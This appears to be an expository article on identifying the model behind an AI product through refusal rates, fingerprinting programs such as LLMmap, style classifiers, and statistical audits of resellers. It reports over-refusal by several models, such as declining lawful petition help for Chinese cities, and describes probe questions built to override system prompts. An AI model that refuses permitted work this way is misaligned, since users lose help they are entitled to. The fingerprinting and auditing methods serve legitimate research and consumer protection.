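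These differences are large, but most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year. Newer results are harder to interpret. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covers a broader range of topics from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and GPT-5 1.2%, so anyone who expected the Chinese model to refuse most would have been misled by the overall rate. The topics were more informative, with DeepSeek's refusals centred on subjects such as freedom of speech in China, while GPT-5's leading category was politics and government.

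A better approach is to ask for the same thing twice and change only the place. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, did this with lawful, non-violent requests, such as help with organising a petition. One version of a request might name Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented towns. Asked in English, the models refused outright at these rates:

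| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The paired design matters because a simpler comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues checked whether Chinese models refuse harmful political requests unusually often compared with other harmful requests. They estimated an effect of 18 points, but randomly shuffling the country labels produced an effect at least that large about a quarter of the time. The estimated effect disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Pairs also help with a product like Oakline's. If the system prompt forbids politics, the assistant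 will refuse both versions, so the tester will see that the pair has failed and won't mistake the shop's rule for Chinese training.

A refusal about China is not enough to identify a model, since the US models also refused 22.9% of the time. Fortune (2026) describes a similar finding from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its researchers, sending requests from Australia, asked the same political questions about ten countries, and American models sometimes behaved as if restrictive countries' speech laws applied in Australia. The size of the gap between models' refusal rates is therefore more informative than its existence.

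Political pairs can at best suggest where a model comes from, but other questions can help identify the vendor. In RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the biology questions and DeepSeek V3.2 refused 0.6%. If a product shows a large political gap and answers all the biology questions, DeepSeek is a much better guess than Kimi.

### What to record

The tester should save the full text of every answer, with the date, the language and any error code, before deciding whether it counts as a refusal. Different rules for counting refusals can give very different results. Pan and Xu counted short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, and this rule agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. The rule will miss a model that answers a different question than the one asked.

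Weidener and colleagues use five labels: full help, partial help, indirect refusal (the answer deflects or narrows the task), direct refusal, and no usable response. The extra labels distinguish models that would look alike in a yes-or-no count of refusals. On dual-use questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3 Next both refused directly in 6% to 7% of answers, but Gemini gave only partial help in 64% of its answers, compared with 16% for Qwen.

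"No usable response" needs its own label because it often means something broke. In a follow-up test, one of the automated judges put this label on many long technical answers. When Weidener and colleagues counted those answers as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93% of requests with no system prompt but only 77% when told to refuse if in doubt. Without those answers, the rates were 15% and 31%.

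*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) offers 16 categories, drawn from public training data and earlier research, that a tester can use to label the reason for a refusal. The main division is between things a model should not do, such as revealing private details, and things it cannot do, such as reading a file it never received. One answer can have several labels. For example, a model without image tools might decline to draw a gory picture both because it lacks the tools and because the
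picture is gory.

Suppose a customer asks Oakline's assistant about mixing bleach and paint stripper. If it replies "I can only help with furniture", the refusal belongs in von Recum and colleagues' "chain of command" category, for refusals that come from the system prompt, and it mostly reveals Oakline's rules. If it replies "That could release toxic gas", the category is information hazard, and the refusal may reflect the vendor's training. If it replies "I don't know what is in that product", the category is missing information. A yes-or-no count would treat all three as the same refusal.

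"Cannot" refusals are useful because the questions that prompt them are harmless and unlikely to trigger a filter. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash never declined a hard factual question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT-5.4 models declined more often as the questions got harder. But these refusals can distort the results of a political test. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some apparent refusals to discuss a politician only meant that the model did not know the person.

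Models also differ in how they give partial help. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and offer another, while Llama tends to refuse completely or not at all. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a test that asks models for fallacious arguments, Claude added disclaimers that undercut about a quarter of its answers, which the other three models hardly ever did. Claude and GPT refused many of the same requests in that test (a correlation of 0.68), so telling them apart may take different questions from those that distinguish them from other models.

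The exact wording of a refusal can also help identify the model. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 often opened refusals with "I can't", Qwen with "I'm sorry" and Mistral with "It's important to note". A new model version or system prompt can change these phrases, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

Language affects both how often models refuse and how they do it. In Liu and colleagues' test, Chinese models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests but 2% of their English ones. Counting only outright refusals made the gap between China and other places look much smaller in Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese than in other languages. Each translation of a question can therefore serve as a separate probe.

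The product's answers and the reference answers should be labelled in the same way. Larsen's two automated judges agreed on 89% of answers, yet Llama's verdicts were inconsistent on 32% of requests by one judge's labels and 27% by the other's. A gap like that, caused only by the labelling, could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

### From counts to odds

Suppose the tester has measured two candidates, A and B, on five questions. The tester then asks Oakline's assistant each question ten times and counts the refusals.

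| Question | A's refusal rate | B's refusal rate | Product's refusals out of 10 | Odds for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 | 256 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the product's answers are if it runs on A than if it runs on B. For a question that A refuses at rate $a$ and B at rate $b$, $k$ refusals in $n$ tries give

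$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^{n-k}$$

On question two, each refusal favours A by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and each answer favours B by the same amount. The three answers cancel three of the seven refusals, and the remaining four refusals favour A by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. The same calculation gives about 22.4 to 1 for question four. If the responses are independent for a given model, the tester can multiply the two ratios, which gives about 5,700 to 1 in favour of A.

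Questions one, three and five don't help the tester choose between A and B, because the two models refuse them equally often. But they can show whether something other than the model is affecting the answers. For example, if Oakline's system prompt told the assistant to decline everything except furniture questions, the product might refuse question three ten times out of ten, which neither model would normally do.

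The figure of 5,700 to 1 looks decisive, but it only shows that A fits much better than B. Suppose there is a model C that the tester never measured. It refuses question two at a rate of 0.7 and question four at 0.3, and matches A and B on the rest. On each of those two questions C beats A by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{3} \approx 1.33$$

so C fits better overall by about 1.8 to 1. That is too little to choose C over A, but it is enough to show that the tester has no good reason to announce A.

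The reference rates are also estimates. If the tester asked B question two only ten times and saw two refusals, B's true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. At 50%, the ratio for that question drops from 256 to about 1.7. With 20 refusals in 100 tries, the plausible range narrows to between 13% and 29%, and even at 29% the ratio stays near 27. The tester should therefore ask the candidates more questions than the product. If a model never refuses in ten tries, the tester should still not enter its rate as exactly zero, since a single refusal from the product would then rule that model out completely.

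System prompts can cause larger errors than any of this. Suppose Oakline's assistant runs on B. Question two is about solvent fumes, and Oakline has told the assistant to send such questions to its phone line, which raises B's refusal rate from 0.2 to 0.7. A tester who knew this would lower the odds for A from 5,700 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Suppose Oakline has also told the assistant to be cheeky, and question four asks for a rude joke about a customer's sofa. B's refusal rate on that question drops from 0.7 to 0.3. With both instructions in place, B behaves exactly like C and fits better than A. A tester who measured B without the system prompt would still wrongly report odds of 5,700 to 1 for A.

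System prompts can cause shifts of this size. Weidener and colleagues tried four variations of the system prompt on five models, using 36 of their questions. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of them and 86.7% when the prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Mistral Large 3 went from 0% to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4% and 100%, though it had little room to rise. Opus 4.7 and Nova Pro were 94 points apart with no system prompt and 13 points apart under the restrictive one. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a qualified researcher unexpectedly raised its refusals on the human-protein questions from 42% to 62%.

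The tester can reduce the problem by measuring every candidate under several system prompts that a furniture shop might plausibly use and checking whether A is still the best match under all of them. It also helps to include both questions that A refuses more often, like question two, and questions that B refuses more often, like question four. If a prompt made B more cautious about everything, the product might refuse question two seven times and question four nine times. The original rates would still favour B, by about 115 to 1, because the extra refusals on question four count against A. This protects against a general change in caution but not against a rule about one topic, such as Oakline's instruction about fumes.

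## Programs that name the model from a few answers

Counting refusals ignores most of what a product writes. Two models can refuse a question equally often but word their refusals differently, and their ordinary answers differ in style too. Several research groups have written programs that compare whole answers and return a model's name. Researchers usually compare the others with LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues.

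### How LLMmap works

LLMmap sends eight fixed questions. Two are about who made the model and which model it is, and two are about how large its training data is and when that data ends. Three others are about how to build a bomb, whether climate change is a pressing issue, and whether 9/11 was real. The last is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Three of the eight begin with text intended to override the system prompt. Only the bomb question is meant to draw a refusal, although some models also decline the identity questions.

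A text embedding model then turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings, such as two polite refusals, get similar lists even if they share few words. LLMmap joins the list for a question to the list for its answer and compresses the result to 384 numbers. Because the input includes the question, the program can still work if a tester rewords it.

The eight compressed lists and a ninth, which serves as a summary, go into a small attention network with three layers. Each layer updates every list by mixing in parts of the others, in proportions set by training. This lets the program pick up combinations, such as a curt refusal from a model that also claims to come from OpenAI. The order of the questions makes no difference. After the third layer, the program keeps only the summary list. The trained part of LLMmap has about 8 million adjustable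 numbers and takes up roughly 30 MB, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

Pasquini and colleagues built two versions of the last step. In the closed-set version, a final layer converts the summary into a score for each model on a fixed list, and the program picks the model with the highest score. The other version outputs the summary itself, which they call a signature. They trained this version on pairs of answer sets, pushing the signatures together if both sets came from the same model and apart if they came from different models. To identify the model behind a product, the program computes the product's signature and finds the database entry with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Adding a model to the database means asking it the eight questions, preferably under several system prompts, and storing the average signature.

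The training data came from 42 model versions, including three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each version, producing 3,150 sets of eight answers. Each application had its own randomness settings and one of 60 system prompts, such as one for a bank's financial adviser or an online shop's help desk. About one in five also inserted retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step.

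They trained the program on half of the system prompts, settings and templates and tested it on the other half. If the same prompts had appeared in both halves, the program might have learned how each model plays a particular bank adviser, and the test would have overstated how well it identifies the model behind a new product. The split makes the results relevant to Oakline, as long as Oakline's system prompt is not much longer or stricter than the ones they wrote.

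### Accuracy on 2024 models

With the fixed list, LLMmap named the right version about 90% of the time after three questions and 95.3% after eight, and further questions added little. It was right at least 90% of the time for 41 of the 42 versions. The exception was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. LLMmap mostly confused it with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which Abacus.AI made by training that Llama model further.

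Tracing an altered model back to its parent is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test in which LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of 22 suspect models and among the top three for 11.

Signatures were less accurate than the fixed list, identifying the model correctly 91% of the time when the network had trained on it. Accuracy fell to 81% when Pasquini and colleagues left the model out of training and added its signature to the database afterwards, a test they repeated for all 42 models. On ten further models, including IBM's Granite 3 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3, accuracy was 82%, and whether the network had trained on a related model made little difference. The 81% and 82% figures are the relevant ones for using LLMmap today, because every model released after 2024 is new to the published network unless the tester retrains it.

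Typical distances varied too much from model to model for a single cutoff to identify models missing from the database. Pasquini and colleagues instead calculated six statistics from the distances to all the entries, such as the mean, the minimum and the variance. They gave these to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. On the ten further models, it correctly judged whether the model was in the database 82.3% of the time. Half the cases involved listed models, so guessing would have scored 50%.

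A tester who uses both steps can expect more errors than from either step alone. If the 82% holds for listed models and the two steps fail independently, LLMmap would both accept a new listed model and name it correctly about two times in three (0.82 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66).

### Newer models and longer system prompts

Li and colleagues retested LLMmap in 2026 on a pool of 27 models that included DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 and Llama 4. They hid 12 of these behind 18 system prompts, ten of which were written in the style of real services and were mostly long. LLMmap ranked the right model first 36.6% of the time and in its top five 74.1% of the time, using reference signatures that all came from one general system prompt. With signatures from many prompts, it ranked the right model first 57.4% of the time, but part of that gain probably came from the pool shrinking from 27 candidates to 12.

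This test used stored signatures, so the fair comparison is with the 81% above, not the 95%. The drop is still large, but both the models and the prompts changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The retest also comes from the designers of a competing method, though they had no evident reason to choose prompts that would hurt LLMmap in particular.

Many of LLMmap's questions would not reach the model in a product with filters. In tests by Li and colleagues, a filter against prompt injection flagged three of the eight questions, and one against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) flagged four. A filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of the 144 questions asked across the 18 system prompts, leaving less than one per product on average. Oakline's assistant is instructed to decline everything except furniture, so it would probably be as unhelpful.

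Their own program, AdaptPrint, avoids this by asking about the product's subject. A separate language model writes a question that needs some reasoning but has a fairly stable answer. For Oakline, it might ask which table finish suits a family with small children and a tight budget. The program then makes three comparisons:

- Every candidate answers the same question, and the program compares its answer with the product's.
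- Every candidate receives the first part of the product's answer and continues it. The program compares the continuation with what the product actually wrote next.
- The product and the candidates all get the question, the product's answer and a follow-up question, and the program compares their replies.

The second comparison relies on the earlier finding that a model usually gives its own answers a higher probability than other models do. A long passage of the product's own text also reduces the effect of the hidden system prompt. AdaptPrint scores each comparison by giving equal weight to similarity of meaning and shared word sequences, then adds up the scores.

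AdaptPrint, which does not use refusals, identified the right model among the 27 candidates 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, and between 56% and 66% of the time with one. It did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers lowered the word-overlap score even when they made the same points. AdaptPrint also requires more queries per product than LLMmap, because the tester has to query every candidate again instead of looking up stored signatures.

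### How much refusals contribute

The bomb question ranks second in individual effectiveness among LLMmap's eight questions, behind the one about who created the model. In a test of defences, Pasquini and colleagues replaced every answer that contained a refusal phrase or the name of a model or vendor, and accuracy fell by more than half. This drop mostly measures the program's vulnerability to tampering rather than the value of refusals for identifying a model, because the program had been trained on the original answers and was then tested on the replacements.

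A better test leaves such questions out from the start. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the refusal and identity questions with other kinds, LLMmap reached about the same accuracy. They also tried three sets of 30 ordinary requests, such as recommending a film or comparing a hybrid car with an electric one, drawn at random from a public collection that developers use to train models to follow instructions. With enough of these requests, accuracy reached 90%, a level the chosen questions reach with only three. The program can therefore work without refusals and the other special questions, but including them lets the tester ask fewer questions.

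In another experiment that supports this, they compared the signature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five versions that other developers had altered. In one version, the developers had removed the model's tendency to refuse, but that version's signature was still the closest of the five to the original, because most of LLMmap's questions have nothing to do with refusal. The signature of a version with extra medical training was the furthest away. That version still refused the bomb question, though in different words, and its answers now named OpenAI as its maker.

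A tester may therefore still be able to identify the model behind a product that filters out harmful questions. For the same reason, a high accuracy figure for LLMmap is weak evidence of how well a tester could do with refusals alone.

### Style in ordinary answers

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) identified models without using questions designed to tell them apart. They gave the same everyday prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. From a single answer, it identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

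Word choice explains much of this. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer into random order, accuracy hardly fell. They list "certainly", "overall" and "such as" among ChatGPT's typical words and phrases, and "according to the text" and "based on" among Claude's. Given only the first token of an answer, the classifier got about half the cases right. But it still scored over 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so the models seem to differ in what they say as well as in how they say it.

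On four small open models, accuracy was 96.3% without restrictions, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text with no formatting. A company that asks for short or unformatted replies would therefore not hide its model. Randomness settings also made little difference. When one model produced two sets of answers using different methods of picking words, a classifier could tell them apart at most 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Sun and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

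However, the 97.1% comes from an easy comparison of five models from five companies, and the classifier needed thousands of answers from each model to reach its best accuracy. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Style is a much better guide to a model's vendor than to its version. All the models in the study date from 2024.

### Forty one-word answers

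The strongest results on current models come from a simpler method. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) gave 94 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, prompts such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", and asked for one-word replies. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has some distinctive answers that it usually repeats, such as "petrichor" for a smell when the others answer "lavender".

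The scoring works much like the odds in the previous section, with words in place of refusals. Suppose an unknown product gives a certain answer to a question. For each listed model, let $k$ be the number of times it gave that same answer, and $n$ the number of times Parikh asked it the question. Let $V$ be the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. The product's answer then earns the listed model this many points:

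$$\log\left(\frac{k + 0.1}{n + 0.1V}\right)$$

The program adds up each model's points over all the product's answers and names the model with the highest total. Adding 0.1 avoids the problem, described earlier, with rates of exactly zero. Suppose model A said "petrichor" seven times out of eight, model B never said it, and $V$ is 20. The fraction is 7.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, so one "petrichor" from the product favours A by 71 to 1.

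Accuracy depends mainly on the number of answers. With each question asked once, Parikh found:

| Questions | Exact model right | Family right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Random guessing would name the exact model 1.1% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. On a slightly smaller set of questions, accuracy with forty answers was 92% using the formula above, but 76% when the program only counted matches with each model's most common answer, and 65% when it measured the overall distance between two sets of answers. Rare answers are often the most informative, and the simpler rules make poor use of them.

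Parikh also ran a blind test on ten models served by a second hosting company. The program correctly named all ten when it used nearly all the questions. It named eight when it used only the best twenty, and one of the two misses was almost a tie. Some of the reference answers may have come from the same host, so the test was not fully independent.

These results depend on the tester being able to ask anything. Parikh tried two short system prompts on 14 of the models. "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking 31 questions four times each brought accuracy back above 90% under both prompts, but neither prompt restricted the topic. Oakline's assistant would probably refuse to name a poet, although it might name a fabric, a tool or a material, which are also on the list. The program is also closed-set, so it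 will identify a new model as whichever listed model gives the answers most similar to the new model's.

Parikh describes a related method, FLIPS, that allows for entries missing from its list. It prompts models for random strings of zeros and ones, which they produce with characteristic biases. Across 237 combinations of model and set-up, FLIPS was right 96% of the time when every combination was on its list and 90% when some were not. But it counts the same model under a different system prompt as a different entry, so an outsider who doesn't know Oakline's prompt couldn't prepare an entry for it.

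### Combining methods and choosing questions automatically

LLMmap's questions and the study of ordinary style can make up for each other's mistakes. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, retrained LLMmap on 14 models and built a separate classifier that reads answers to everyday questions. In simulated applications, LLMmap was right about 75% of the time and the style classifier about 79%. (LLMmap's score is again well below 95%. They trained it on the less random half of the temperature range and tested it on the more random half, which may be one reason.) To combine the two, they took a weighted average of the probabilities for each model $M_k$:

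$$P_{\text{final}}(M_k) = \alpha\,P_{\text{LLMmap}}(M_k) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{style}}(M_k)$$

Suppose LLMmap gives model A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.4, while the style classifier gives A 0.2 and B 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined scores are 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B, so the combination picks B because the style classifier favours B by more than LLMmap favours A. The combination was right up to 86.5% of the time. It helped most where one method was weak. For example, LLMmap recognised DeepSeek in 75% of cases and the style classifier in 99%, while the combination recognised it in every case.

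Bhardwaj and Mishra also tried having one language model question the product about its identity while another judged the replies and suggested better questions. This method identified the model correctly only 31.6% of the time, and adding it to the other two methods did not improve the results.

Programs can also choose the questions. LLMmap's set came from a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever question raises accuracy most. Parikh used a similar search and reached 81% accuracy with ten chosen questions, compared with 67.5% with ten random ones, asking each question twice. When he ran the search separately on two halves of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same. Many questions are therefore about equally good, and a tester doesn't need to find one perfect set.

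A greedy search never drops a question it has already picked, so it can miss a better combination. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. A program proposes a set of questions, retrains LLMmap's classifier on it and receives a reward that rises with accuracy and falls as the set grows beyond eight questions. Over many rounds, it finds sets about as accurate as LLMmap's own. The method takes a lot of computing for no clear gain in accuracy, but it could help someone who needs a new set because filters have learned to recognise the old one.

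### Identifying a model from conversation

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, wanted a method that someone monitoring the product would not notice. They had one language model, the "detective", pose as an ordinary customer or acquaintance in short conversations with the model they were testing. The 70 topics included booking a flight and persuading a friend to join a charity run. They ran six models under 40 system prompts and collected 240,000 labelled conversations.

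White and colleagues counted words and short strings of letters, added measures such as punctuation and reply length, and trained a simple linear classifier on these features. It named the right model 98% of the time, and distinguished OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with 95% accuracy. But there were only six candidates, none of them among the largest current models. LLMmap had seven times as many candidates, which made its test harder in that respect. White and colleagues also used ordinary cross-validation, in which each conversation takes a turn in the test set, so the same system prompts probably appeared in both training and testing.

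The second task was to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. A match could show that two scam accounts belong together, and a mismatch could show that a product has changed since last month, though neither result names the model. The program reads both conversations together and gives the pair a score. In the main test, every non-matching pair used the same model with two different system prompts, none of which had appeared in training.

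They report the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the program gives a random pair of conversations from the same agent a higher score than a random pair from different agents. A program that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the matching pair higher has an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of matching pairs that the program correctly identifies against the share of other pairs that it wrongly calls a match, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient.

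The AUC was 0.768 with one conversation from each agent and 0.943 with 50. AUC does not measure how often the program is wrong at a particular cutoff. With one conversation, at a cutoff where the program wrongly matched 9.5% of different agents, it caught only 36.7% of the true matches. With 50, it wrongly matched 7.3% and caught 76.1%. The exact rates are uncertain, because an appendix table lists 46.5% caught at a 5% false match rate for single conversations, and a stricter cutoff on the same curve cannot catch more true matches.

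White and colleagues tested the method on three models that had not appeared in training, and it still worked, with an AUC of 0.75. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by about 0.10, but it was still 0.94 with ten conversations per agent, so a shop could not hide a change of system prompt just by passing its answers through a second model.

They also tried the program on real products. In August 2026 they collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants, replaced the airlines' names, and scrambled details such as destinations and flight numbers. The program then judged whether two conversations came from the same airline's assistant. With the opening message removed as well, the AUC was 0.867 for single conversations and 0.927 with 50. On chats between suspected scammers and a simulated victim, the AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 without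 the messages that scammers had repeated word for word.

None of the airlines discloses which model its assistant runs on, so White and colleagues could use the airline test to check only the linking of conversations, not guesses at the model. The 98% for naming models therefore comes entirely from agents they set up themselves. Pasquini and colleagues likewise ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled.

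## Testing whether a service runs the model it advertises

Checking an advertised model is easier than naming an unknown one, because the tester can compare the service with the vendor's own endpoint. If Oakline buys access to what a reseller calls GPT-6 Sol, it can test that claim even if the reseller's real model isn't on any list of candidate models. Oakline also chooses the system prompt for both the reseller and the vendor's endpoint, which removes the largest source of error in the earlier methods unless the reseller adds hidden text.

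Comparing a service's answers word for word with those of the advertised model doesn't work, even with randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several hosts of two small open models and to their own copies, always taking the most probable next token. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to compare the two sets of answers statistically.

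### A two-sample test, step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a two-sample test. The starting assumption is that the service and the reference give each possible answer with the same probability, and the test measures how badly the collected answers fit that assumption. It runs as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
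2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each side, which makes 250 from the reference and 250 from the service. They cut answers off at 50 tokens.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count over pairs from the reference, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
4. Combine the three averages into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
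5. Shuffle all 500 answers into two random piles and recompute the number, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.
6. Reject the assumption if the p-value is below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5%.

With $P$ for the reference, $Q$ for the service and $\bar{k}$ for the average number of matching positions, the statistic is

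$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

Suppose two official answers agree at 12 positions on average, two of the reseller's answers also agree at 12, and a mixed pair agrees at 7. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. If both endpoints ran the same model, mixed pairs would also agree at about 12 positions and the statistic would be near zero. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a statistic of 10 or more, the p-value is 0.008 and Oakline rejects the reseller's claim.

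The 5% limit sets how often an honest service fails by chance. The test's power, which is how often it catches a real difference, depends on what the difference is. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered copies of a model, so a typical altered copy would pass nearly one time in four. Outright swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap except those within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about 75%.

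They then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies were selling four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That sounds like a swap, but Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference answers, which a different randomness setting could explain. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

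### Five multiple-choice questions

Newer tests need less text. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options even when the choice is arbitrary, much as they favour certain words in Parikh's one-word answers. The tester asks the official endpoint each of five questions 1,000 times and records how often it gives each answer. Each audit then asks the reseller each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

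Here are invented counts for a question about colours:

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoint, 1,000 replies | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Reseller, 50 replies | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Reseller, expected if the model is the same | 29.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

The expected row comes from pooling both sets of replies. Pearson's chi-squared statistic takes each gap between an observed and an expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results for both endpoints. Here it is about 9.3, which, with three colours, gives a p-value of about 0.009.

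Suppose the other four questions give p-values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. A plain average would be 0.44, which would hide the one informative question. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test instead. For $J$ questions with p-values $p_j$,

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(T)$$

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, so one strong result can outweigh four weak ones. In this example the combined p-value is about 0.048, just low enough to reject.

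Miao and colleagues tested all 240 cases in which a service advertises one of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but runs another. For each of the four advertised models they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. With ten replies per question instead of 50, accuracy was 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the stored reference cost at most 96 cents.

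The same arithmetic should work for refusals. Oakline could sort the replies to a borderline question into refused, partly helped and answered, and compare those counts instead of colour counts.

A dishonest reseller could learn to recognise five fixed questions and forward only those to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make this harder by using 100 ordinary questions from real chat logs and asking each only once. The tester uses a copy of the advertised model to generate 100 answers to each question, then ranks the service's single answer among them by how unlikely its words are under that model. If the service runs the same model, its answers should fall at every rank equally often, while a surplus at either end suggests a different model. The test requires the model's weights, so Oakline could use it to check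 a Llama model but not GPT-6 Sol.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues simulated this and estimated the share of substituted requests from the mix of replies. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. They assumed that the share stays constant and that the substitute is one of their 16 models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share, and uses the data to determine how many queries it needs. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for single answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The reasoning is that an honest host's unusual settings tend to shift all the answers, while occasional substitution leaves a few odd ones.

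### Quantised copies, new versions and changed settings

The most common difference between a service and its reference may be quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. The model is otherwise the same, but rounding the weights changes the probability of each word slightly.

Tests often detect that a model has been rounded to 4 bits but often miss rounding to 8 bits. Zhu and colleagues scored tests from 0 to 1 by how reliably they caught a substitute as its share of the requests rose from none to all. On three small models, their own test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies but only between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit ones. Cai and colleagues trained style classifiers like those of Sun and colleagues, which did no better than chance on 8-bit copies. Gao and colleagues had reported that the MMD test had good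 power against 8-bit copies, but when Cai and colleagues reran it, it caught fewer than 20% of 8-bit copies of smaller models. It did better on larger models, but its detection rate on those fell to about the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the requests went to the 8-bit copy.

A service that passes the test may still be running an 8-bit copy. A customer who was promised full precision and paid for it would have grounds to complain, but the difference probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which vendor's refusals they are reading, since 8-bit copies also score close to the originals on most benchmarks.

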